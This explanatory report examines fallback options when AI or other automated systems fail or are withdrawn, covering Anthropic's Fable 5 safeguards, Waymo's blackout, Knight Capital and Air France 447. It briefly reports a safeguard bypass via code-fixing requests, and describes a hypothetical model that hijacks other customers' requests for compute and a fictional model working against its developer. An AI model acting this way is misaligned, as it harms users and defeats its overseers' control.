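Published figures for how often Fable 5 falls back range from under 5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected higher figures from independent testers. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, saw a fallback on about 8 per cent of its tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35 per cent. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all its questions on biology and cybersecurity.

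These figures are compatible because Anthropic counted sessions in ordinary use, while the testers counted tasks in difficult exams, many of them about science. Anthropic's figure is the right one to quote for ordinary use around the time of launch, though it comes from the company's own early data and the classifiers have changed since.

The figure measures how seldom customers needed the fallback while Fable 5 was available, not how well they would manage with the fallback alone. An average also hides how much more refusals affect some kinds of work than others. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent, taking it from second place to ninety-fourth. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or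 drug development. If a drug company used it anyway, the fallback might do much of the work.

### Whether anyone can see the switch

Anthropic's apps told users from the start when a question about cybersecurity or biology went to Opus 4.8. But according to *Behold Mythos!*, also in The Batch, Fable 5 gave degraded answers to requests about building the most capable language models. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, a long document about its tests and safeguards, but did not tell users when it happened.

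Many users objected. Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologized and said it would send these requests visibly to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so engineers need time to make it robust. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests, which Anthropic said had let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms. The company decided this had been the wrong trade-off. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should stop refusing these requests altogether.

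The critics had a good case. Unless a company knows it has received a weaker answer, it will treat that answer like any other and won't know to check the work more carefully or send it elsewhere.

Software can miss a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 even when Anthropic intends it to be visible. Bricken and colleagues warn that if the classifiers block a request before any text appears, the response begins with Opus 4.8's answer, and nothing in the stream marks the change. Later requests in the same conversation go directly to Opus 4.8, also without a marker. The reliable evidence of the switch is in the usage record, which arrives at the end. A company that logs only the model it requested will credit Fable 5 with work that Opus 4.8 did.

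Professional testers ran into the same problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, which testers had to search to find out which model had done each task. They then had to decide whether to count the fallback's answers. Artificial Analysis published a blended score that included them. Vals AI published one score that included them and another that treated refusals as failures.

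The team behind Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks that Fable 5 had done alone from those in which Opus 4.8 had taken part. The pass rates were 22.8 and 17.6 per cent. The two sets contained different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect how hard they were. (The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its official evaluation for another reason, because Anthropic would have kept its secret questions for 30 days.)

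### The withdrawal of June 2026

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to it and to Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained. Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in errors, and new ones started on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Opus 4.8 and the company's other models remained available.

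The order concerned a suspected weakness in the monitor. The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood officials had learned that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular set of program files and fix any flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that probably no developer could make its safeguards impossible to bypass. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a method that worked broadly, although Anthropic had said at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

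Whoever was right about the severity, the dispute shows a weakness in switching request by request. If a classifier misses a dangerous request, the main system answers it instead of the fallback. For someone who distrusts the classifiers, withdrawing the whole model is the only dependable way to switch.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce. According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, Anthropic also announced that Fable 5 would now fall back to Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 first replaced Fable 5 completely and then kept a larger share of its work.

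There is little evidence of how the withdrawal affected customers. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026), by the software company Cosmic, describes the company's own experience but gives no measurements. Cosmic had automatically moved its customers' AI agents to Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 returned, Cosmic left the agents on Opus 4.8 unless a customer chose to switch back, and recommended that model as the default because it continued to perform well in most cases. This fits the claim that an earlier model is good enough for most work. But Fable 5 also cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, which is a reason to stay with the cheaper model even if it is noticeably worse.

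Supporters of returning to an earlier model can still find much support in this episode. Anthropic removed its best public model on the evening the order arrived, and its customers could still use Opus 4.8, a capable substitute from the same company, through the same interface. Opus 4.8 was already in daily use, answering Fable 5's flagged requests since the launch.

This was an easy test, however. Most customers had used Fable 5 for no more than three days and had been working with other models the week before. OpenAI's rollback was a similarly easy test, since it began only three days after the company finished releasing the faulty update. Neither case shows what would happen to an organization that had spent a year adapting its work to the newer model and cut its staff to match.

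An earlier model from the same supplier also gives no protection when a problem affects all of the supplier's models. The outage of 3 September took down newer and older Claude models together, and President Trump's order of February 2026 covered all of Anthropic's technology. The June order, however, happened to name only the two newest models.

### Misuse and misaligned aims

Anthropic's switches away from Fable 5 were a response to the risk that people would misuse a very capable model to break into computers or develop weapons. A less capable model reduces that risk because it gives them less help. An earlier model would not necessarily be safe if the main system turned out to have harmful aims of its own, because the earlier model could have the same aims. In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8, so going back would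 not obviously have reduced it.

The GPT-4o case comes closer, since sycophancy was a fault in the model's own behaviour. But OpenAI knew when the behaviour got worse and had a version from before that point. If a model had a hidden aim, its developer might not know which version first acquired it.

O'Brien and colleagues considered this problem in an imagined case. A user asks a language model, Model D, to develop a universal antiviral drug. The model decides it needs more computing power, so it intercepts other customers' requests to other copies of itself and replaces them with pieces of its own project. Customers start to receive answers unrelated to their questions. When more than 3 per cent of answers draw complaints, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users, who continue to get strange answers. The security team shuts the model down completely before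 dawn, without waiting for the chief executive to wake up.

The company then decides not to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether those models could behave in the same way. It also presses other developers to keep any existing model off the internet if its training used more than 70 per cent as much computing as Model D's. The 70 per cent figure is invented, but the rule is one way to decide how far back to go. A model trained with half the computing might qualify as a fallback, while last month's version probably would not. In the meantime, safety-critical customers would need software without AI, or people.

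OpenAI faced a milder version of this when the internal model took unwanted actions. Pausing access gave the company time to investigate before it relied on the model again. An internal research model is easier to pause than one that runs a customer's business, so a bank or a ministry might not be able to pause theirs.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, has two endings. In one, the leading AI developer finds evidence that its newest model, Agent-4, has been working against it. The company shuts Agent-4 down, returns to older, weaker models, and then trains new ones whose reasoning people can read. Unlike the companies in the real cases, it uses the older models to keep going while it builds a more trustworthy replacement. The scenario is fiction, so it offers no evidence that the method would work. The plan also depends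 on the older models not sharing Agent-4's aims, which a real company would have to check before restarting them.

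## The case for people as the last fallback

Supporters of human fallback usually accept machines as the first fallback. An earlier model or a rule-based system can keep an insurer working while engineers find out what went wrong. But either can also fail, and the reason for withdrawing the main system may apply to the earlier model too. Supporters therefore want people who can do the work themselves as the last fallback, even if the organization has to pay for staff and training it seldom needs.

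### Cases that nobody foresaw

A rule-based system can handle only the situations its designers anticipated. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a set of principles from the Biden White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, argues in its chapter *Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback* that any automated system will fail in some situations, however rigorously engineers test it, and that the public deserves review by a person when that happens. Its simplest example is a building manager who opens the door when the card reader fails.

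In another of its examples, Colorado required people claiming unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone. No human alternative was readily available, so many people couldn't get their benefits. A backup program with the same requirement would have shut out the same people, but a clerk could have checked a driving licence.

Suppose a river floods a town and a thousand households claim on their insurance in one morning. The insurer's rules require photographs of the damage, but the police are keeping everyone out of the flooded streets. A claims manager can accept the fire service's map of the flood instead, because she knows the photographs are meant to prevent fraud and the map does that well enough for now.

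This argument was stronger when automation meant fixed rules. A language model can respond sensibly to many situations that nobody wrote a rule for, and an earlier model might also have suggested the map. Supporters can reply that an organization reaches its last fallback only after losing or withdrawing its models, so it can no longer use their judgement. The manager can also learn things that aren't in the file, for example by driving to the edge of the flood and asking the police what they have seen.

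### Who answers for a decision

Someone who loses a benefit or a job may want a person to explain the decision and think again. A program can produce an explanation, but a court can't hold it liable and a minister can't dismiss it. The Blueprint describes a fraud-detection system for unemployment insurance that mistook small discrepancies in people's files for fraud. It cost them wages and tax returns, and they had no chance to explain themselves to anyone. (Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly billed welfare recipients, is a better-known case.)

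Having a person present isn't enough. In another of the Blueprint's examples, a hospital's software confused a woman's medication history with her dog's, and she couldn't get pain relief. She worked out the mistake and told her doctors, but they were afraid to override the system. The White House therefore asked that when a person overturns a decision, the organization enter the new decision everywhere the old one went, undo the old decision's effects and take steps to prevent the same error.

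An organization could meet much of this demand without anyone doing routine work by hand. A director can answer for a program's decisions much as she answers for an employee's. An appeal is different, because someone has to decide the case afresh instead of just running it through the same program again. That person needs to know the rules, find the file and have enough practice to notice when the program is wrong.

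### Skills that fade without practice

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several other countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. It advises operators of dams, power stations and similar sites on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check the AI's output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

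Automated fallbacks can leave staff even less ready to step in. If an earlier model takes over smoothly whenever the main system fails, staff may go for years without doing the work themselves, and each improvement to that fallback gives them less practice. An organization that has kept the computers and files can restart an old program in an afternoon, but it can't hire and train fifty adjusters that quickly.

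Supporters distinguish a fallback that staff have practised from one that exists only in a document, which usually assumes that everyone will "switch to manual" when the AI fails. In a practised fallback, staff know which events trigger the switch and who may order it, and managers have watched them keep the work within safe limits without AI. A demanding test is whether the organization could run without AI for 72 hours this week, under pressure. The organization could measure how long staff take to gain safe control, how many errors they make and what share of them has taken part.

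Chemical plants have separate safety systems that can shut equipment down within seconds without AI. Suppose an AI system has chosen a distillation column's settings and sorted its alarms for three years. If the AI failed, the operators could still stop the column safely, but they might struggle to keep it running. Managers might expect them to stabilize it within half an hour, then learn from an exercise that it takes much longer and that one of the junior operators has never run the column without the AI.

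*AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, sets out a schedule for such exercises. AWS recommends that companies using AI agents first rank their processes by how much harm a failure would do, then write *runbooks*, or emergency instructions, for the processes where failure would do the most harm. Each runbook covers the steps, the passwords and other access people will need, how long the work should take and when to return to automation.

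Every three months, staff talk through the steps without carrying them out, which catches old phone numbers and missing instructions. Twice a year they do the work by hand in a test environment. The company also decides in advance what will trigger the switch to manual work, so nobody has to argue about it during an emergency. AWS's examples are an agent error rate above 50 per cent for 15 minutes and a complete outage lasting 5 minutes.

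According to AWS, the most dangerous mistake is keeping the runbook on a system that depends on the agents, because nobody can read it there during an outage. Another mistake is relying on a procedure that only one or two people know how to carry out.

AWS gives no data on how well its schedule works. Two exercises a year in a test environment would show whether the instructions are correct, but probably not whether thirty adjusters could get through a normal day's claims. An insurer could test that by switching off the AI for a day and giving its adjusters real claims. Service would be slower that day, which may be why an organization would rather not practise its plan.

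### What official texts require

Official texts deal with two kinds of alternative. A human alternative is a person who can consider a case or do the work, and a technical one is a backup program or a safe way to shut down. A rule that requires one doesn't necessarily require the other.

The Blueprint made the strongest demands for human staffing. It called for staffing in proportion to what was at stake, and for immediate human help where a delay would do harm, as with voting or access to a building. It also asked organizations to keep this help available for as long as they used the automated system, and to publish average and maximum waiting times. The Blueprint was never law, however, and the White House page that carries the chapter is now archived with a notice that the material is "frozen in time".

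The Blueprint was also mainly about individuals. A benefits office with five good appeals officers might have satisfied most of it but still been unable to pay a hundred thousand claimants by hand.

The EU's AI Act is law, but its main requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. These systems include many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. Under the human oversight rules in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to decide not to use it, to override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. They don't have to be able to do the system's work after stopping it.

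The EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Their makers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", but don't have to. *Recital 75*, part of the law's introductory explanation, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation. A company could thus use a second model, a rule-based system or a clean shutdown as a technical alternative to human fallback.

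Both articles were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed this in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

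The advice from CISA and its partners comes closest to addressing what should take over from AI. They recommend a way to return any process run with AI to "traditional automation or manual", and performance and safety thresholds below which a site stops using AI. A power station that went back to its ordinary control software would meet the first recommendation without anyone working the controls by hand.

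In their guidance, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate still hold humans ultimately responsible for safety and advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" at such sites. However, operators don't have to follow this advice.

None of the three fully adopts the view that people must be able to take over all the work. The Blueprint called for people who could correct mistakes, the AI Act will require people who can stop a system, and CISA and its partners accept older automation as a substitute.

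### Whether people decide more accurately

Supporters of human fallback often assume that experienced staff will make good decisions without the machine. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s by comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. In a typical study, a clinician reads a patient's file and predicts whether the patient will recover. A formula makes the same prediction from a weighted sum of a few facts.

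In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies on health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, they did about equally well. The formulas' advantage remained even when the experts had more experience.

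Later studies had similar results. In 2013 Nathan Kuncel and colleagues reviewed studies of hiring and college admissions. Predictions of job performance improved by more than 50 per cent when a formula rather than an expert combined the information about each applicant. In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues asked volunteers to predict which defendants would reoffend. They could match an algorithm when told the right answer after each guess, but did worse without that feedback. Many caseworkers don't find out for months whether they were right, if they find out at all.

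An organization that switches from a simple formula to staff judgment for repeated predictions may get worse results and will almost certainly get slower ones. Robyn Dawes showed in the 1970s that even formulas that gave every fact the same weight, and were simple enough to work out by hand, often did better than experts.

This research is a weaker objection to keeping people than it first appears. It concerns predictions that someone can later check against a result, but an asylum appeal or a lending policy may never produce a result that everyone accepts. It also compares two ways of combining information already collected. A person still has to examine the patient or interview the applicant and record what matters. If an insurer's staff had to take over, they could gather the facts themselves and use a printed scoring sheet for the routine part of the decision.

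Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book began this debate, also described a case where a person should overrule the formula. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema this week because he goes most weeks, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should predict that he'll stay at home. This supports the argument from unforeseen cases, but people tend to find too many such exceptions. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that when clinicians were free to depart from a formula, they made more wrong corrections than right ones. An organization that lets its staff overrule a scoring sheet should therefore ask them to write down their reasons, and later check whether they were right.

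### The San Francisco blackout

The other difficulty is scale. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went out, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

Waymo's cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. Sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks out of caution when its service was new. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

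Waymo (2026) described how the checks failed that day in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal and the remote workers took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply and added to the congestion. Waymo had been calling cars back to the depot since about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended its service and sped up parking or recalling the rest. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

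Between noon and eleven that night, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo pointed out that some of these stops were in ordinary traffic rather than at dark traffic lights. In over 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to fetch the others. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that city officials put that number at more than 60. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves.

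These figures come mostly from Waymo, which had an interest in presenting the evening well. They still show how a human fallback can fail even when everyone does their job correctly. A small team is usually enough because few cars need help at once. In February 2026 the company had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), or one for every 43. During the blackout, many cars sent the same request at the same time.

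Waymo responded by reducing how often its cars request help from staff. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and they can mark part of a city as having no power. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told a city hearing in March 2026 that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at a junction where the lights are out.

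Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that remote workers are there for the moments when the system doesn't respond as it should. She said the federal government should therefore make sure companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure.

Waymo's change suits the problem it had. The cars had already crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights that day, so they seem able to handle most such junctions. But the change removes a precaution and helps only in emergencies that Waymo has programmed its cars to recognize. An earthquake might leave rubble in the road and cut the phone network that connects cars to remote workers. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that, given how the blackout went, regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake.

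### People for exceptions and appeals

Defenders of human fallback can answer both objections by giving people a narrower role. They want people to handle exceptions and appeals, not to make every routine prediction or approve every turn at a junction. The formula or the fallback program can do the rest.

US elections already divide work this way. Many states use software to check whether the signature on a postal ballot matches the one on file. The software is less reliable for some voters, including those with disabilities, short or hyphenated names, or recently changed names. In 2022 at least 24 states required a way for voters to correct a rejected ballot, according to the White House. Election officials contact the voter, who can supply a new signature or other information. Officials don't have to compare every signature, and voters can still respond when the software misjudges theirs.

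The blackout fits this division. Crossing a dark junction was routine work that night, and sending so many crossings to people caused the backlog. The exceptions were the few dozen cars that never drove away, and someone had to go and move each one. Police officers also took over from the traffic lights, directing vehicles by hand.

Appeals also keep people in practice. An officer who decides twenty disputed claims a week has to know the rules and read the files, so she is better prepared to take over than a colleague who has only watched a dashboard. She would still need exercises in working at speed, because routine claims have to be decided faster than appeals.

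The narrower claim depends on exceptions staying rare and on having a way to identify them. A flood or an earthquake can turn thousands of ordinary cases into exceptions within an hour. If the organization has also had to withdraw all its automation, the staff handling those exceptions must do the routine work too. The organization then has to leave some work undone, and it can decide in advance which work that will be. A benefits office might keep enough trained staff for appeals and emergency payments, and let changes of address wait until the computers are back.

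## The case against relying on any standby system

Any fallback, whether a verified program, an earlier model or a team of trained staff, has to work when something else has already failed, often after months of disuse. Some engineers think this makes a fallback a hazard in itself, and would rather put the effort into making the main system sound or making sure it can stop safely.

Jacob Gabrielson, a senior engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argues this in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, which explains why Amazon almost never uses fallbacks in its own services. He defines a fallback as a different mechanism for getting the same result. He does not object to *failover*, in which another copy of the same system takes over. By these definitions, an insurer that switches from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 has fallen back, while one that switches to another server running Opus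 5 has failed over.

Gabrielson objects to building fallbacks into software that has to respond in real time, but he accepts that they are necessary in the physical world. If an airport's display boards fail, for example, staff have to write the gate numbers on whiteboards, even though whiteboards are hard to read and soon out of date.

### Amazon's outage of 2001

Engineers can't easily test a fallback because the conditions that trigger it, such as many machines being overloaded at once, are hard to reproduce. Bugs can stay hidden for years, and by the time they surface, the people who wrote the fallback have probably forgotten how it works. A fallback must also be worse than the main system in some way, or the company would use it all the time. Customers therefore get slower or poorer service when something else is already going wrong.

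Around 2001, Amazon's shopping website began showing up-to-date delivery speeds next to its products. The speeds came from a supply-chain database that couldn't handle the site's traffic, since one page might list 25 products or more. So engineers put a cache, a store of recent answers, on each web server. If the cache failed, the server would query the database directly.

This fallback worked for months, until the caches all failed at about the same time. Every web server then queried the database, which locked up. The servers hung waiting for it, and the whole site went down. Amazon's warehouses depended on the same database, so they stopped worldwide too. Without the fallback, the site's pages would only have been missing delivery speeds. According to AWS, simulating a cache failure beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because it arose only when caches failed on many machines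 together. Waymo's remote workers faced a similar surge during the San Francisco blackout.

Amazon now prefers to improve the main system, for example by choosing a more reliable database, rather than build a standby. Where that isn't enough, a service can return an error and let the program that called it try again. It can also send out data before anyone needs it. Amazon's cloud computers receive their security credentials, which stay valid for many hours, in advance, so a short interruption in the supply does no harm.

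Gabrielson's article grew out of an internal Amazon essay, *Modes Considered Harmful* (2006), which treats the number of *modes*, or distinct ways of operating, as one of the most important measures of a distributed system's complexity. Sha's reliability formula has no term for the switch between two systems, and it assumes that a failed fallback leaves the organization no worse off than before, whereas Amazon's in 2001 left the company much worse off.

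The argument is weaker when an organization withdraws its AI for reasons other than an outage. A better database or retrying can help when a service breaks, but not when a ministry has been legally ordered to stop using a model or a company suspects its model of having harmful aims. Extra copies of the suspect model would not help either, since they would have the same aims. Both organizations must either use something else or stop the work.

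A company can stop part of a service and keep the rest running. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* advises companies on how to do this. If the main copy of a database can't accept changes, other copies can still answer queries, and a queue can hold the changes until the main copy returns. An insurer could likewise keep accepting and storing claims while its AI is out of service. Customers would wait longer, but the insurer wouldn't be using an untested program to decide whether to pay them.

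### Old code at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after an old program started running by mistake. Its staff tried a rollback, which made matters worse. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

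Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counting step to an earlier part of the router without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

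In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

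When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Staff looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working.

Removing a recent change is a natural response to sudden trouble, and OpenAI did this with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. But when Knight went back to its older code, incoming orders still carried the flag, which activated Power Peg in that code. The rollback therefore spread the fault to servers that had been free of it. OpenAI's rollback probably avoided this problem because a user's question means much the same to either version of a chatbot.

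In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left it with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

Knight could have limited the damage by halting trading. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were building up, but had not connected the limit to anything that would stop trading. The router also did not compare outgoing orders with incoming ones. The SEC found that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Even a crude automatic stop would have served Knight better than its rollback, and nobody would have had to find the cause first.

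### The Space Shuttle's backup computer

Knight's old code was left in place through neglect, but even the standby system that NASA carefully planned for the Space Shuttle delayed the first launch. Four of the Shuttle's computers ran identical software, so one serious bug could have disabled all four in flight. In 1976 NASA decided to load a fifth computer with different software, written by a different company. This computer tracked the flight by reading the sensor data that the main computers requested, and astronauts could switch control to it manually.

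On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the scheduled launch, the crew turned on the backup, but it would not synchronize with the main computers. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) traces the problem to the main software. Garman was deputy chief of the division responsible for the spacecraft's software at NASA's Johnson Space Center.

The first main computer had miscalculated the time when it started up 30 hours earlier, and it had begun almost all its regular tasks one cycle late. A few tasks used a separate calculation and ran on time, which made them appear one cycle early. The backup ignored any channel on which data arrived at an unexpected time, because a failing main system might otherwise have corrupted it. It therefore ignored two of the four groups of critical channels.

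The cause was a small change in an apparently unrelated part of the software. About two years before the flight, programmers had reused a routine that contained a short delay. A year later they lengthened the delay slightly to solve another problem. After that, each start from scratch had a 1 in 67 chance of producing the timing error. Most simulations skipped the full start to save money and began from a stored restart point. The error had apparently occurred in one laboratory about four months before the flight, but anyone who tried again would almost certainly have seen a normal start.

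If the starts were independent, testers would have needed 47 full starts for an even chance of seeing the error once, and about 200 for a 95 per cent chance. NASA would have learned very little from a single successful rehearsal. The engineers cleared the fault by restarting the computers that Friday night, and the Shuttle flew on Sunday.

Garman did not consider the bug dangerous to the flight. The main computers had run for almost 30 hours without trouble, and the error mattered only because the backup depended on precise timing. NASA had also changed the main software late in its development so that the backup could follow it. People on the project still disagreed about whether having the backup made the Shuttle more reliable overall, or whether the main software would have matured better without a backup to complicate it or serve as a "crutch".

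The Shuttle's two-day launch delay supports the claim that a standby system adds complexity, but it doesn't show that NASA should have gone without one. If all four main computers had failed halfway to orbit, the Shuttle could not have stopped and waited as it did on the launch pad, and the backup would have been the crew's only means of control.

### Air France flight 447

An aircraft in cruise can't stop when its automation fails. On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris switched from normal law to alternate law, the second of Airbus's flight-control layers. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, and all 228 people on board died.

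The monitor worked as designed. The flight computers normally use the median of three airspeed readings and reject one that differs too much from the others. If the remaining two also disagree, or if the value in use drops by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to alternate law. The BEA's official report, *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand while the captain was resting.

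In normal law, the aircraft won't stall, or lose lift from its wings, even if a pilot pulls the stick fully back. In alternate law that protection is gone and the pilots have only a warning. The nose responds to the stick much as before, but the left and right controls act directly on the wings, so the pilots have to correct any roll themselves. The cockpit screen showed that protections were lost, but not that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings, information that would have pointed the pilots to the right procedure.

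The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute while losing speed. Within a minute it was outside the range in which it could fly. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The warning then became misleading, because the computers treated the sensors that detect a stall as invalid when measured speed fell below 60 knots, and the warning stopped. If the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the sensors became valid again and the warning resumed. On at least two occasions he appears to have reacted by pulling the nose back up.

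The airspeed displays were wrong for about a minute at most, but the aircraft was stalling by the time they recovered. Neither co-pilot had trained in hand-flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. The airline's plan relied on the crew to steady the aircraft and then work out what was wrong, but the BEA concluded that surprise can take away both abilities at once.

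A Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter in May 2026, reversing a 2023 acquittal. Prosecutors focused on poor training and the companies' failure to follow up on earlier incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Both companies deny criminal liability and blame pilot error, and Airbus said it would appeal.

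The crash of Air France Flight 447 supports the idea that a fallback can discourage people from repairing the main system, although removing the fallback would not have saved the flight, because the computers had no reliable airspeed to work with. Airbus, Air France and the authorities already knew that ice crystals could block the probes. The BEA found that they had considered the risk under control because a procedure for lost airspeed existed, even though crews had repeatedly failed to follow it. Air France was replacing the probes with a newer model and had modified its first aircraft on 30 May, two days before the crash.

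### How a fallback decays

A fallback that works when an organization sets it up may not work a year later, even if nobody changes it. An earlier AI model may no longer be available, because it usually runs on the supplier's computers and the supplier decides how long to keep it.

In late 2025 Anthropic's documentation promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, went out of service after about 22 months. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove a preview of GPT-4.5 from its API three months later, less than five months after releasing it. Google retired the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro a year after its release. Suppliers can change their notice periods, so an organization that depends on an earlier model should have the retirement date in its contract.

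Anthropic also committed in November 2025 to preserve the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment keeps it possible to bring back an old model but doesn't entitle customers to that. Before an old model could assess a claim, someone would have to load its weights onto suitable computers and connect those to the customer's software.

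Even if the model is still available, the prompts, forms and databases used with it change. Suppose an insurer switched from an earlier model to a newer one a year ago. Since then, its staff have rewritten the prompts to suit the newer model, added a question about flood barriers to the claim form and replaced the policy database with one that returns dates in a different format. The earlier model would still answer if the insurer went back to it, but it might misread the dates and be given prompts that nobody had tested on it. Power Peg failed in a similar way. Its code stayed the same, but Knight moved the counting step it depended on and gave its flag another meaning.

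People's knowledge also fades. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's loss, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The firm had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so some recipients may not have recognized the name.

### Keeping a fallback ready

Defenders of fallbacks can accept all this and reply that the fallback should be used more often. Gabrielson partly agrees. Where a fallback is essential, Amazon runs it as often as possible in normal operation. A service may run the main method and the fallback all the time and choose between their answers at random, which shows whether both are working. He describes this as a form of failover rather than a fallback.

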